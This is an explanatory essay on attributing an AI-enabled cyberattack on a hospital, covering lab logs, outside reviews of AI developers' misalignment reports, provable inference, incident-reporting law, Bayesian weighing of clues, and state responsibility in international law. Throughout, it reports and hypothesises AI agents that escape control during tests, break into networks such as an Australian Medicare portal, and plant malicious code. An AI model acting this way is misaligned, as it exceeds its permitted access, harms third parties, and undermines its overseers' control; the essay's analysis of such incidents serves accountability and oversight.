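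The reviewers did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk. They could also compare the internal report with the public one, and examples withheld from the public made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Partial access was enough to test Anthropic's argument and to find a place where the public version was too flattering, but not to check the facts in the report or find out what Anthropic had left out. In the hospital case, investigators who received only a summary from the company in C would be in much the same position.

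METR's next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on more information, including a private version of the report and a lot of other unpublished data. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, it considered a factor above two plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

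The public could check very little of METR's assessment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Even people who saw that evidence could interpret much of it in more than one way. METR's greater access made its opinion better informed, but everyone else had to take more of that opinion on trust. A government that distrusted METR, or American organizations generally, would have little reason to accept it.

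METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Investigators in the hospital case should ask for the same right, because such disclosures reveal few company secrets and keep readers from mistaking a heavily redacted report for a complete one. Anthropic had loosened its terms in mid-October, about three weeks before METR published these last two reports. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that six METR evaluators now have access comparable to an employee's and can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto.

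### How a developer could prove its innocence

Suppose the company in C had nothing to do with the attack. It can search its logs and report that it found nothing, but an honest search can miss relevant records. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic's first search relied on an AI agent to find the relevant records, and the agent overlooked some. For the second search, Anthropic scanned far more transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The second search was much better, but it still covered only the records that Anthropic has.

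Cryptography could supply some of the missing evidence of which model version produced a response. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that lets a company commit to a specific model and later prove that a response came from it. However, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times.

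FlashProve also can't establish an alibi, because it can prove that a model wrote a particular response but not that it didn't write another. If the company proved that its model wrote a million harmless responses that night, A could reply that it was asking about a different one. To rule out a harmful response, the company would have to account for everything all its computers were doing, which would require records it had started keeping beforehand. Even this would clear only its own computers, because a thief could have run the weights elsewhere.

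An innocent developer's best evidence will therefore often come from others. It might be a model on the seized server that doesn't match the developer's own, network records from an outside provider, or another company's logs that contain the hospital's server names.

### What companies must keep and report

The law already requires some of these records, though mostly for other purposes:

| Rules | Records to keep | Deadline for reporting |
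|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs, for at least six months | 15 days after learning of a serious incident; 10 for a death; 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Information about serious incidents and possible fixes | "Without undue delay" |
| California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025 | Unredacted originals of the safety documents a company publishes, for five years | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
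| China's Cybersecurity Law and 2025 incident-reporting measures | Network logs, for at least six months | Four hours for more serious network incidents; one hour for operators of critical infrastructure |

The AI Act's duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending regulation, which A&O Shearman (2026) dates to July 8, took effect on July 27, 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the regulation postponed the duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and to August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended use, so the duties may never cover a general-purpose agent that somebody uses to attack a hospital.

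The EU duty to report serious incidents involving general-purpose models is already in force. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026. The firm adds that whether an event counts as a "serious incident" depends on its consequences. A voluntary EU code of practice from 2025 sets more specific deadlines of two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights.

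Under SB 53, theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If the company in C were Californian and somebody stole its model, it might have no duty under the law to report the theft until a patient was hurt. SB 53 also does not require developers to keep customers' logs.

China's deadlines are by far the shortest, but they come from general cybersecurity rules and apply to whoever runs the affected network. Separate rules from 2023 require companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to explain their training data and algorithms to regulators on request.

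Six months may not be long enough. Sardianos and colleagues point out that intruders can stay hidden for a long time and that lawsuits take longer still. They suggest keeping the hashes for years, even after a company deletes the contents to protect its users. Investigators could then check any copy of a deleted conversation that turned up elsewhere, though they could not recover the conversation from its hash.

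Victims usually have to report sooner than developers. According to HSF Kramer, European organizations have 72 hours to report a breach of personal data, and essential services must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. If A were in the EU, its ministers could know about the damage within a day and hear nothing from the developer for weeks. OpenAI took almost three months to tell Australia that one of its agents had broken into the Medicare statistics portal.

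A's ministers might not hear from the developer. Companies send incident reports to the authorities that regulate them, and SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public-records law. Investigators in A would probably have to ask C's government for a copy, even if they suspected that government of ordering the attack.

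## How much each piece of evidence should count

Suppose the investigators in A have collected all the records they will get. Some of the evidence points to B's government, and some suggests that nobody meant to attack the hospital. To combine the evidence into one judgment, they can estimate each clue's *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the clue is under one explanation than under another.

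Rootclaim, a project that applies probability theory to disputed events, gives the example of a confession that 60% of guilty suspects would make but only 15% of innocent ones would. Its ratio is 60:15, or 4:1. A clue that is equally likely whether the suspect is guilty or innocent has a ratio of 1:1 and shouldn't change anybody's mind, even if it looks sinister.

A ratio of 4:1 does not mean that the suspect is 80% likely to be guilty, because that also depends on how likely guilt was beforehand. People make this mistake so often with DNA evidence that a teaching module from the US National Academies trains readers to spot it. The correct rule is

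posterior odds = prior odds × ratio of clue 1 × ratio of clue 2 × …

The prior odds are the odds before anyone considers these clues, and the posterior odds are the odds afterward. The clues have to be independent, meaning that under either explanation, finding one doesn't make another more likely.

By the same rule, a canary match is only a lead, because the prior odds for any one session among thousands are very low.

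### An invented case

Suppose only two explanations of the hospital attack are left. Either B, a rival of A, ordered it, or an agent got out of control during a test at the private AI lab in C. All the numbers here are invented.

B has hacked A's agencies before, so A's analysts start with odds of 3:1 that B is responsible. Then they consider three clues.

The attack came from servers in B. The analysts first put the ratio for this evidence at 4:1, assuming that a lab's agent would run on the lab's own machines. They cut it to 1.5:1 after somebody pointed out that an agent with internet access and a way to pay can rent servers anywhere, and that B has plenty of cheap ones.

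The hospital's records show thousands of commands, most of which failed. The analysts think a runaway agent is five times as likely as a state's hackers to produce so many failed commands, so they give this evidence a likelihood ratio of 1:5, state to agent.

B refuses to open the server company's records. The analysts think B would refuse 90% of the time if it were guilty and 70% of the time if it were innocent. The likelihood ratio of guilt to innocence is therefore 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3:1.

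| Step | Ratio (B ordered it : runaway agent) | Odds so far | Probability that B ordered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | – | 3:1 | 75% |
| Servers in B | 1.5:1 | 4.5:1 | 82% |
| Noisy, mostly failed commands | 1:5 | 0.9:1 | 47% |
| Refusal to open records | 0.9:0.7 | 1.16:1 | 54% |

The result is close to 50%. If the analysts had kept their first figure of 4:1 for the servers, the result would have been about 76%, and A's ministers might well have accused B in public.

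Now suppose the lab finds the attack in the logs of its own test, and outside experts confirm that the commands and times match the hospital's records. The analysts judge this evidence 1,000 times as probable if the lab's agent was responsible as if B ordered the attack. Multiplying the odds that B ordered it by 1:1,000 lowers the probability to about 0.1%.

The match has to show that the lab itself was running the agent, as OpenAI's records did in the Hugging Face case. If the match showed only that a customer's account was responsible, the customer could have been B, and the ratio would be far from 1:1,000.

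### Suspicion, shared sources and forgery

The three original clues, taken together, favor the runaway agent by about 2.6 to 1. B came out slightly ahead only because A suspected it from the start. People who agree about every clue can still reach very different conclusions:

| Prior odds that B ordered it | Prior probability | After three clues | After the log match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:1 | 91% | 79% | 0.4% |
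| 3:1 | 75% | 54% | 0.1% |
| 1:1 | 50% | 28% | 0.04% |
| 1:3 | 25% | 11% | 0.01% |

The prior should be based on how often each kind of event happens. In 2024 an analyst could reasonably have thought it far-fetched that a lab's agent would break into a stranger's network during a test. By late 2026 four American developers had admitted that their agents had done this, so a prior formed before then is out of date.

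Analysts can also go wrong by counting one fact several times. Suppose the hospital attack used servers in B, a web address registered in B, and a payment in B's currency. If the analysts counted each at 1.5:1, the three together would come to about 3.4:1, and the final probability would rise from 54% to 72%. But anyone who rents a server in B may well also get a local web address and pay in local currency. Rootclaim handles this by ordering the clues and judging each one assuming the earlier ones are known. Given the servers, the payment is probably worth about 1:1.

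The chance of a false flag limits how strong any clue can be. Let *f* be the probability that somebody would plant a particular clue if B were innocent. The ratio against B can't exceed 1/*f*. Suppose the seized server contains an order to attack the hospital, apparently from B's army. If there is a 2% chance that the real attacker would forge such an order, the ratio is at most 50:1, however authentic the document looks.

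Honest mistakes also limit how much a match should count. In DNA cases, the chance that a stranger's profile matches by coincidence may be less than one in a billion, but the chance that a laboratory mixed up the samples is much higher. Kaye (2025) treats the two as separate questions in *Reference Guide on Human DNA Identification Evidence*, a chapter in a manual for US judges. The 1:1,000 for the lab's logs likewise assumes that, if B were guilty, the chance of a faked or mistaken match would be no more than one in 1,000. If that chance were one in 100, the probability that B ordered the attack would rise from 0.1% to about 1%, which is still very low.

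Refusing to open records is weak evidence because even innocent states normally keep secrets. If only 10% of innocent states refused, the ratio would be 9:1 and B's probability would rise to 89%. An investigator who treats a refusal as proof of guilt is in effect assuming that innocent states rarely refuse.

### The Rootclaim debate

Rootclaim's founder, the entrepreneur Saar Wilf, put its method to a public test by offering to bet $100,000 on any of its conclusions against anyone willing to debate him. Peter Miller, a programmer with no debating experience, challenged its conclusion that COVID-19 had probably come from a laboratory in Wuhan, and each man put up $100,000.

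The two sides held three video sessions, on the early cases, the virus's genes, and how to weigh the evidence. In each, they presented arguments for about an hour and a half, then spent three hours answering questions from the judges and each other. The biotech entrepreneur Yuri Deigin stood in for Wilf on genetics. Both sides agreed on the judges, Will van Treuren, who had a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician with experience in virology. Each judge received $5,000 for roughly 100 hours of work.

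In early 2024 both judges decided for Miller, who argued that the virus had passed from animals to people at Wuhan's Huanan market, but Wilf did not change his mind.

The judges also wrote down their own calculations, as did two people who had followed the debate, the blogger Scott Alexander and the researcher Daniel Filan. The results were very far apart, as Alexander's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* records:

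| Person | Final odds |
|---|---|
| Wilf | About 530:1 for a lab leak |
| Alexander | 17:1 for a natural origin |
| Filan | 25:1 for a natural origin |
| Van Treuren (judge) | 285:1 for a natural origin |
| Stansifer (judge) | 1,300:1 for a natural origin |
| Miller | About 500 quintillion to 1 for a natural origin |

Miller's figure was a joke. Alexander later apologized for presenting it as serious, and explained that Miller was mocking odds of 700 million to one that Wilf had mentioned during the debate. But even without Miller's figure, the highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of about 700,000. The estimates from the four people who weren't debating differ by a factor of nearly 80, although they had all heard the same arguments.

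Wilf disagreed most with the judges about how much it mattered that the first confirmed cases were at the market. Miller reasoned that about one in 10,000 people in Wuhan worked there, so a virus from a lab had about that chance of first turning up there. Wilf objected that this was only half of a likelihood ratio. A natural outbreak could also have started somewhere else, and he put its chance of starting at that market at no more than 3%. Dividing 1/10,000 by 3% gives about 1:300, which is much weaker evidence than 1:10,000.

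Wilf also thought that a crowded, badly ventilated market was a likely place for the first visible cluster wherever the virus came from, and pointed to later Chinese outbreaks that began in markets. Miller answered that contaminated frozen food had caused those. Wilf ended up counting the market as only about 1:2 against a lab leak, while the judges used 1:1,000 and 1:2,000. Alexander began at 1:10,000 and weakened it to 1:500, partly to allow for how sure Wilf was, an adjustment that may be sensibly humble but was a rough guess rather than a measurement.

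Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, blamed the loss partly on his own caution. He had avoided extreme ratios to allow for error, but Miller had not, and Wilf thought the judges had ended up somewhere between the two. This is a danger whenever people average estimates from opposing sides, because the side with more extreme estimates has more influence on the result. But both judges said their calculations had only supplemented their ordinary reasoning, so averaging probably doesn't explain the verdict.

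A reader told Alexander that the debate had given too little weight to China's concealment of evidence. Alexander replied that China had hidden evidence of a natural origin too. For example, it denied that the market sold raccoon dogs, although a virologist had photographed them there. If a government would hide evidence under either explanation, the concealment does little to show which one is true. It is harder to dismiss the reader's second point, that investigators should trust released evidence less when a government withholds some, because the government chose what to release.

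Later calculations have not settled the question. The economist Andrew Levin multiplied four ratios (2.3, 20, 27 and 12) to get 14,900:1 for a lab leak. The last two ratios depend on where the early cases were, so a bias in how doctors found those cases could distort both. The physicist Michael Weissman, who also favors a lab leak, criticized Alexander's calculation line by line in *Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, and Weissman (2026) still disputes the evidence for the market.

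In *Open Thread 446* (2026), Alexander reported winning $250,000 by betting that two more years of evidence would not turn superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, toward a lab leak. When polled, they still favored a natural origin at about the same rate as before. The poll measured opinion and can't show where the virus came from. But Alexander said he had also been betting that decisive evidence rarely appears four to six years after an event. If the same is true of AI incidents, investigators will mostly have to rely on the evidence they save early on.

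### Is it worth using numbers at all?

Stansifer doubted that a calculation like this was an appropriate way to estimate the odds. Van Treuren thought it made people's reasoning easier to inspect but not more objective.

The 54% in the hospital case looks far more precise than it is, because it comes from multiplying guesses. Suppose the analysts accept any prior from 1:1 to 5:1, and allow the servers to count from 1:1 to 2.5:1, the failed commands from 1:8 to 1:2, and the refusal from 1:1 to 1.5:1. The result could then be anywhere from 11% to 90%. An honest report would give that range and express low confidence in any single figure. Including the log match brings the whole range below 1%.

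People who leave out the numbers are still guessing. A minister who says that the servers obviously implicate B is also assuming a high ratio, but nobody can see it. The analysts in the invented case could correct their 4:1 because somebody had written it down.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2025), in *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis*, thinks the likelihoods are more of a problem than the priors. "Lab leak" covers several different stories, each of which would leave different evidence, and analysts also have to decide what counts as evidence. The same is true of "B ordered it." Suppose a runaway agent would produce noisy, failed commands 75% of the time, and B's own hackers would do so 15% of the time. Those figures give the 1:5 ratio in the invented case. But state hackers also use noisy tools like ARTEX. If half of B's attacks used such a tool and were noisy 60% of the time,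 while the rest were still noisy 15% of the time, the average for B would be 37.5%. The ratio would shrink to 1:2, and B's final probability would rise from 54% to 74%. Analysts can deal with this by splitting each explanation into versions, but they then have to estimate many more numbers.

They may also have left out the right explanation. The 54% figure is valid only if either B or the lab's runaway agent was responsible. If a criminal gang fits the evidence as well as the agent does, the probability that B was responsible falls to about 37%, even though they have learned nothing new about B.

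Rootclaim rejects the objection that a one-off event has no probability. It argues that every event is unique, including a basketball game, and that people still predict games from features they share with earlier ones. It suggests that a few dozen past cases are usually enough. This is reasonable for murders or basketball, but investigators have far fewer well-documented cases of runaway agents, nearly all of them from 2026 and from American companies, so any prior will be rough.

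Outsiders may also be unable to check the inputs. In *Controversy over different estimates of covid origins probabilities* (2025), Gelman compared Weissman's analysis with a World Health Organization report that cautiously favored a natural origin. Gelman is an expert in this kind of statistics but couldn't judge the virology. He leaned toward the report because he had to rely on somebody. A's ministers would be in the same position if a log match were disputed, and B's ministers would rely on different experts.

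People can also adjust the numbers until they get the answer they expected. Alexander's first calculation, which contained errors, gave a 99.999% probability of a natural origin. He planned to ignore it and keep his estimate of about 90%. The corrected version gave 95%, which he said was close to his real view only by coincidence. He was probably right to distrust the first result, but a calculation adds little to people's intuition if they accept it only when the two agree.

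Alexander suggested training five people in Rootclaim's method and checking whether they reached similar answers independently. Wilf doubted this would convince many people, but admitted he had no better idea. Investigators of an AI incident could similarly have analysts from several countries write down their ratios before they see one another's work or learn what the total implies.

Investigators could also publish a likelihood ratio for each clue, with their reasons, and let each government supply its own prior. Forensic scientists often do this with DNA matches, giving a court the likelihood ratio and leaving the prior to the judge or jury. B would surely start from a lower prior than A, but it would have to say which ratios it disputed and why.

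## When a state or a developer is responsible in law, and what must be proved

A and B could agree on every fact about the hospital attack and still disagree about whether B was responsible for it. A state is legally responsible for conduct only if the conduct counts as its own and breaks one of its international obligations, so it is not responsible for everything its citizens do or everything that happens on its territory.

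The rules on what counts as a state's own conduct come from articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty. But as Chen and colleagues explain, international courts treat the ones on attribution as customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and accept that they have to. Four of them matter most here:

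| Article | Whose conduct counts as the state's | What happens if they exceed their orders |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | State organs, such as an army, a ministry or an intelligence agency | It still counts, as long as they act in an official capacity |
| 5 | Private bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority | It still counts, on the same condition |
| 8 | Anyone acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | Acts beyond the instructions generally don't count |
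| 11 | Anyone whose conduct the state later acknowledges and adopts as its own | It counts as far as the state adopts it |

None of the articles treats an AI agent as a person, so lawyers have to ask about the people who deployed it.

### Effective control

Article 8 is the hardest to apply, because states often act through people they can disown. The main precedent is Nicaragua's 1986 case against the United States over its support for the contra rebels. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, held that the United States would be responsible for the rebels' abuses only if it had "effective control" of the operations in which they were committed. According to Malik and colleagues, even financing and equipping the rebels, selecting their targets and planning their operations did not meet this test.

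The International Court of Justice (ICJ) applied the same test when Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men after taking the town of Srebrenica. The court accepted that the government in Belgrade had financed the Bosnian Serbs and paid some of their officers' salaries, but found no proof that it had ordered or controlled the massacres (*Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007*, 2007). Under this test, a state must have controlled the particular operation, not just had general influence over the group that carried it out.

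The UN tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia used a looser test of "overall control," under which a state is responsible for the actions of an organized armed group if it supports the group and helps plan its general activities. Some scholars think this test suits cyberattacks better, but Chen and colleagues conclude that it is not yet the law. It also might not cover a loose collection of hackers, because it applies to organized armed groups.

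If B's intelligence service gave a gang money, chips and a copy of ARTEX, and then left it alone, the gang's attack on the hospital would not be attributable to B under article 8. Many people would find this result unsatisfying. The service presumably knows the rule and could stay out of the attack to avoid attribution.

### Four agents

Four versions of the hospital attack show how much depends on who was running the agent.

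*B's army ran the agent.* The attack is B's under article 4, and A does not have to prove that any officer controlled each command. Malik and colleagues point out that writers on autonomous weapons often apply article 8 here, which makes the case harder than it needs to be. B would still be responsible if it showed that the agent was only supposed to map the network, because an officer who shuts down a foreign power grid without permission, using official equipment, still acts for the state. The same should be true when software replaces the officer, although no international court has ruled on such a case.

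This rule may already cover a real incident, in which the UK AI Security Institute's agent tried to slip malicious code into a stranger's software project. The Institute is part of a government department, so the attempt was probably the UK's conduct in law, though nobody intended it. That does not settle whether the UK broke an obligation to another state.

*A contractor ran the agent.* B's government hired a firm to map the hospital's network, and the firm's agent went on to shut it down. If B's law had empowered the firm to exercise governmental authority, the shutdown would be attributable to B under article 5. If the firm had no such authority, article 8 would apply, and B could argue that the shutdown went beyond its instructions. The outcome might depend on a contract that A has never seen. But instructions don't have to be detailed, so if a state gives a contractor's agent a vague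 and aggressive goal, much of what the agent does may fall within that goal.

If a private lab lost control of the system, none of the four articles applies, at least at first. OpenAI being American does not make its breach of the Australian Medicare portal the conduct of the United States. Under article 11, C's government could adopt its lab's attack as its own, but only by clearly taking responsibility for it at the highest level. Praising the lab, or quietly benefiting from what it stole, would not be enough.

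*A thief ran a model stolen from a state-funded lab.* Funding a lab does not make the lab's conduct the state's. Even if the lab were a government agency, the attack would still be the thief's conduct. A near-perfect match between the model on the seized server and the lab's weights would prove almost nothing about C's legal responsibility for the attack.

### Responsibility for failing to act

State A can also accuse State B of failing to stop the attack, without having to prove that B directed anyone. This claim relies on due diligence, a state's duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to harm other states.

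The leading case is the International Court of Justice's *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949). Two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in October 1946, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain alleged that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. The court decided that such a grave charge needed more certainty than the evidence provided, and it never established who had laid the mines. But it found Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the minefield and had not warned the ships. A summary of the case by UNEP, the UN's environment agency, traces the duty to warn partly to every state's obligation not to knowingly allow its territory to be used against other states' rights.

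In the hospital case, A should therefore send B the address of the rented server as early as possible, with enough evidence to show what the server is doing. If B leaves the server running for a week while the agent attacks more hospitals, A can hold B responsible for leaving it running, even without knowing who rented it. If the attack had already ended when B received the message, A would have to show that B knew about it earlier.

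A state can be responsible for failing to prevent a crime it did not commit. In the Bosnia case, the judges cleared Serbia of committing genocide but found that it had failed to prevent the massacres at Srebrenica. Serbia had influence over the Bosnian Serb forces, could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk, and did nothing. The judges did not require proof that Serbia would have succeeded had it tried. A state must use the means reasonably available to it, but it is not responsible merely because they fail.

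That duty came from the Genocide Convention, so it is only an analogy for cyberattacks. The judges were not certain enough that an attempt by Serbia would have prevented the massacres, so they declared that Serbia had broken the law but awarded Bosnia no compensation. If the agent's operator could have moved to a server in another country within minutes, B might argue that shutting down the first server would have made no difference.

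Governments also disagree about whether due diligence is binding in cyberspace. A 2015 UN report lists it as a voluntary norm, and the United States and the United Kingdom have questioned whether it is a legal obligation. The European lawyers who worked with Chen believe that a state must at least stop an ongoing wrongful operation that uses its infrastructure.

In an AI incident, the hardest part to prove may be what a government knew. If the lab in C tells its regulator that an agent is loose, C's government knows about the danger and arguably has to act. If the law gives the lab 15 days to report, the attack may be over before the government hears of it. Laws that require faster reporting would therefore help victims by getting attacks stopped sooner and by making it harder for governments to claim they did not know.

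Due diligence fits stolen weights less well. If a thief takes a model from C and runs it in B, the attack uses B's territory. A could argue that C should have warned other countries about the theft, as Albania should have warned the ships. But the mines were in Albania's own waters, so this argument would extend the rule considerably.

### How strong the evidence must be

International law has no single standard of proof. Chen and colleagues list four that appear in international cases. The strictest is proof beyond reasonable doubt. Clear and convincing evidence makes a claim highly probable, and a preponderance of the evidence makes it more likely than not. Prima facie evidence is enough only if the other side fails to rebut it.

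In the Bosnia case, the International Court of Justice (2007) required a very high standard for the gravest charges and a slightly different one for failures to prevent them. Outside a courtroom, the requirements are much less clear:

| Decision | What the evidence must show |
|---|---|
| The ICJ finds that a state committed genocide | "Fully conclusive" proof, including proof that the conduct was the state's |
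| The ICJ finds that a state failed to prevent or punish genocide | A high level of certainty, appropriate to the seriousness of the charge |
| A state takes countermeasures | No agreed standard, though several governments speak of reasonable or sufficient certainty |
| A state publicly blames another | No agreed standard |

The same evidence can therefore be enough for one decision but not for another. If the analysts' invented figure of 54% for B's guilt were reliable, it would just meet a standard of "more likely than not" but would be far below "fully conclusive."

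Governments' position papers are vague about how certain a state must be of an attribution before it takes countermeasures. Estonia asks for reasonable rather than absolute certainty, Germany for a sufficient level of confidence, and the Czech Republic for a sufficient degree of certainty. Brazil warns that the difficulty of attribution does not justify a lower standard of proof. The prevailing view is that the evidence should be stronger when the planned response is more severe.

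The European and Chinese lawyers disagree about how much evidence a state needs before it responds. The Europeans think no standard of proof applies outside a court, but a state acts at its own risk, and its response may be unlawful if it has blamed the wrong country. The Chinese lawyers think the state should have to meet some threshold of evidence first, though they are unsure whether anyone can define it. The European approach gives the responding state a reason to be careful, but a wrongly blamed country learns of the mistake only after the response.

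### What kind of evidence persuades the court

The ICJ is wary of material from a single source or prepared specially for the case. It prefers records made at the time by people with direct knowledge, and pays particular attention to statements that hurt the speaker's own side. It would therefore be wary of a report that A's intelligence service wrote for the trial, but would value logs from the night of the attack if A could show that nobody had altered them.

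The judges also gave no weight to the fact that a prosecutor had included a charge in an indictment, because it is only one party's allegation. US indictments are often the most detailed public accounts of who carried out a cyberattack. But the indictment of the six Russian officers over NotPetya and Olympic Destroyer would not by itself prove the case against Russia, so the United States would have to produce the underlying evidence.

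Some of that evidence may come from breaking the law, for example if A's hackers secretly copied the disks of the rented server in B. The Corfu Channel case is a precedent. The British navy swept Albanian waters without permission to recover the mines, and the judges condemned the operation but relied on what it had found. Chen's Chinese colleagues think that states should not base public accusations on unlawfully obtained evidence. The Europeans think a state may use such evidence but must answer separately for breaking the law to get it.

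### What a court could infer from withheld logs

If B refuses to open the server company's records, A may have no direct proof. The judges faced much the same difficulty over the minefield, according to IILJ's *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case United Kingdom v. Albania* (2016). They held that because a state's exclusive control of its territory can make direct proof impossible to obtain, the victim may rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence. Such evidence carries special weight when a series of connected facts leads to a single conclusion. The mines' location alone, however, neither made Albania responsible nor required it to prove its innocence.

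In that case, the judges inferred from several consistent facts that Albania knew about the mines. Albania had kept a close watch on its waters, had protested about the British fleet but never about the minelaying, and had not warned shipping.

The judges did not infer anything from secrecy alone. When Britain refused to produce some naval orders, citing naval secrecy, they drew no conclusion against it.

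The Bosnia case was less favorable to the victim. Bosnia wanted to use documents of the Supreme Defence Council, a top military body in Belgrade, but Serbia had blacked out parts of them as military secrets. Bosnia argued that withholding those parts should shift the burden of proof to Serbia, at least on whether the killers' conduct counted as Serbia's. It also asked the ICJ to demand complete copies and to draw its own conclusions if Serbia refused.

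The judges declined to demand the documents, pointing out that Bosnia had plenty of other evidence, especially from the war crimes tribunal. They noted the suggestion about drawing conclusions but drew none openly. The court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, dissented and thought the court should have asked for the full documents. His objection had merit, because the majority held Bosnia to a standard of fully conclusive proof without asking for the records most likely to supply it.

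So A should not expect to win just because B withheld some logs, which is consistent with the earlier calculation, where B's refusal counted for little. But other facts could make the refusal more damaging. Suppose B's cyber agency routinely monitored the rented server, publicly complained the next day about A's attempts to inspect it, and never mentioned the attack. A court could reasonably infer that B had known what the server was doing, which would support a claim that B had failed to act.

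It would be much harder to infer that B had ordered the attack. The same facts would also fit a criminal gang that B tolerated, or a lab's runaway agent that B had noticed and chosen to ignore. In the Bosnia case, the judges would accept a pattern of conduct as proof of genocidal intent only if that pattern could point to nothing else.

A court would also have to ask who actually controlled the logs. If a model host in C held them, B's control of its own territory would not explain why A lacked them. If a private company in B held them, the court would have to ask whether B could have forced the company to hand them over. The company might also have deleted them on schedule before anyone asked for them. A readiness profile like the one in the HANSARD design would help a court check this.

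A state that accuses another may never get to argue its case before the International Court of Justice (ICJ), because the court can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. China, Russia and the United States have not accepted it for disputes in general. States therefore make most accusations over cyberattacks through press releases, indictments and sanctions, which no international judge reviews.

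### Should accusers have to show their evidence?

In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that accusations of wrongful acts against states "should be substantiated." This norm is voluntary and doesn't specify how much evidence is enough or who should see it. Chen and colleagues found no state that accepts a legal duty to publish the evidence behind an accusation. Russia comes closest by urging states not to blame one another publicly without technical evidence, a position that serves its interests because other states often accuse it.

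The legal scholar Kristen Eichensehr (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution*, argues that a government that publicly accuses another state should have a duty to publish enough evidence for others to repeat the analysis or confirm it with evidence of their own. The government could still choose to say nothing. She describes the standard as roughly a "verifiable preponderance," meaning that the accusation must be more likely than not to be true and that outsiders must be able to check it. Her model is Mandiant's report on APT1, which included technical appendices.

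She argues, in part, that accusers will be more careful if they have to show their evidence. Without evidence, only allies are likely to believe them. In 2020 the Czech foreign ministry endorsed an accusation that Russia had attacked Georgia while acknowledging that it did not have the primary forensic evidence.

She also worries that false claims nobody can check may distort customary law for everyone, since that law depends partly on what states do. For example, a state could falsely claim that a rival shut down its power grid, then cite the supposed attack as evidence that states regard power grids as fair targets.

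When Eichensehr was writing, the United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands had all rejected a duty to publish evidence for public accusations, most likely because publishing it can expose intelligence sources and methods. She replies that a government with this concern can keep its accusation private. She also notes that the United States has published detailed accusations without apparent disaster, and that governments can often use evidence from private companies instead of secret intelligence.

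This reply works well for technical evidence but less well for evidence of who gave the orders. Server addresses and malicious files can link the hospital attack to a known group. But if only an informant in a ministry can link that group to B's government, A cannot safely publish the link that matters most. Under Eichensehr's rule, A would then have to accuse only the group, or charge an individual without naming B. She accepts that this might mean fewer public accusations. That seems acceptable in such a case, because the accusation against B is also the one that could do the most damage if false.

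AI adds another difficulty because a private company may hold the evidence that outsiders need. Anthropic gave the indicators from the GTG-1002 campaign only to selected partners. Eichensehr's rule would not bind companies directly, although she wants them to follow it voluntarily. But a government that had named China based on Anthropic's public report would probably have failed her test. The Hugging Face attribution would come closer to passing because two companies separately found the same evidence.

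### One attack, three findings

Malik and colleagues restate and extend the Tripartite Attribution Framework, which requires three separate findings about an autonomous cyber operation. They apply it to NotPetya, Stuxnet (malware that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges) and Volt Typhoon (a campaign inside American infrastructure that the US government attributes to China).

| Finding | What it requires | Stuxnet | NotPetya | Volt Typhoon |
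|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical: whose system acted | Several independent forensic clues that point to the same state | Strong | Resolved | Weak |
| Operational: who deployed it | A record showing who authorized and configured the system | Not met | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| Command: who commanded the deployment | A commander who knew, or should have known, what kind of acts to expect and did not take reasonable steps to prevent unlawful use | Not met | Undocumented | Cannot be resolved |

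Separating the findings is sensible because it stops a minister from treating evidence about a system as evidence about a general. But the second and third findings are extremely hard to establish, and the public record doesn't establish either in any of the three cases. An accused state is unlikely to hand over the order that authorized an attack.

A does not need all three to hold B responsible. If A can prove that a unit of B's army ran the agent, article 4 is enough, even if the commander's name and the written order never come out. The command test comes from the criminal law on individual commanders. It can be hard to meet even there, because an agent working at machine speed may do harm before its commander has any warning. Malik and colleagues cite a ruling of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal that awareness of just any risk is not enough, although the International Criminal Court's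 statute sets a lower bar for military commanders.

The framework's first question is also which state's system acted, and that has no good answer if the agent belonged to a private lab or ran on stolen weights. The framework would work better as a checklist for investigating a suspected military operation than as a test that every accusation must pass.

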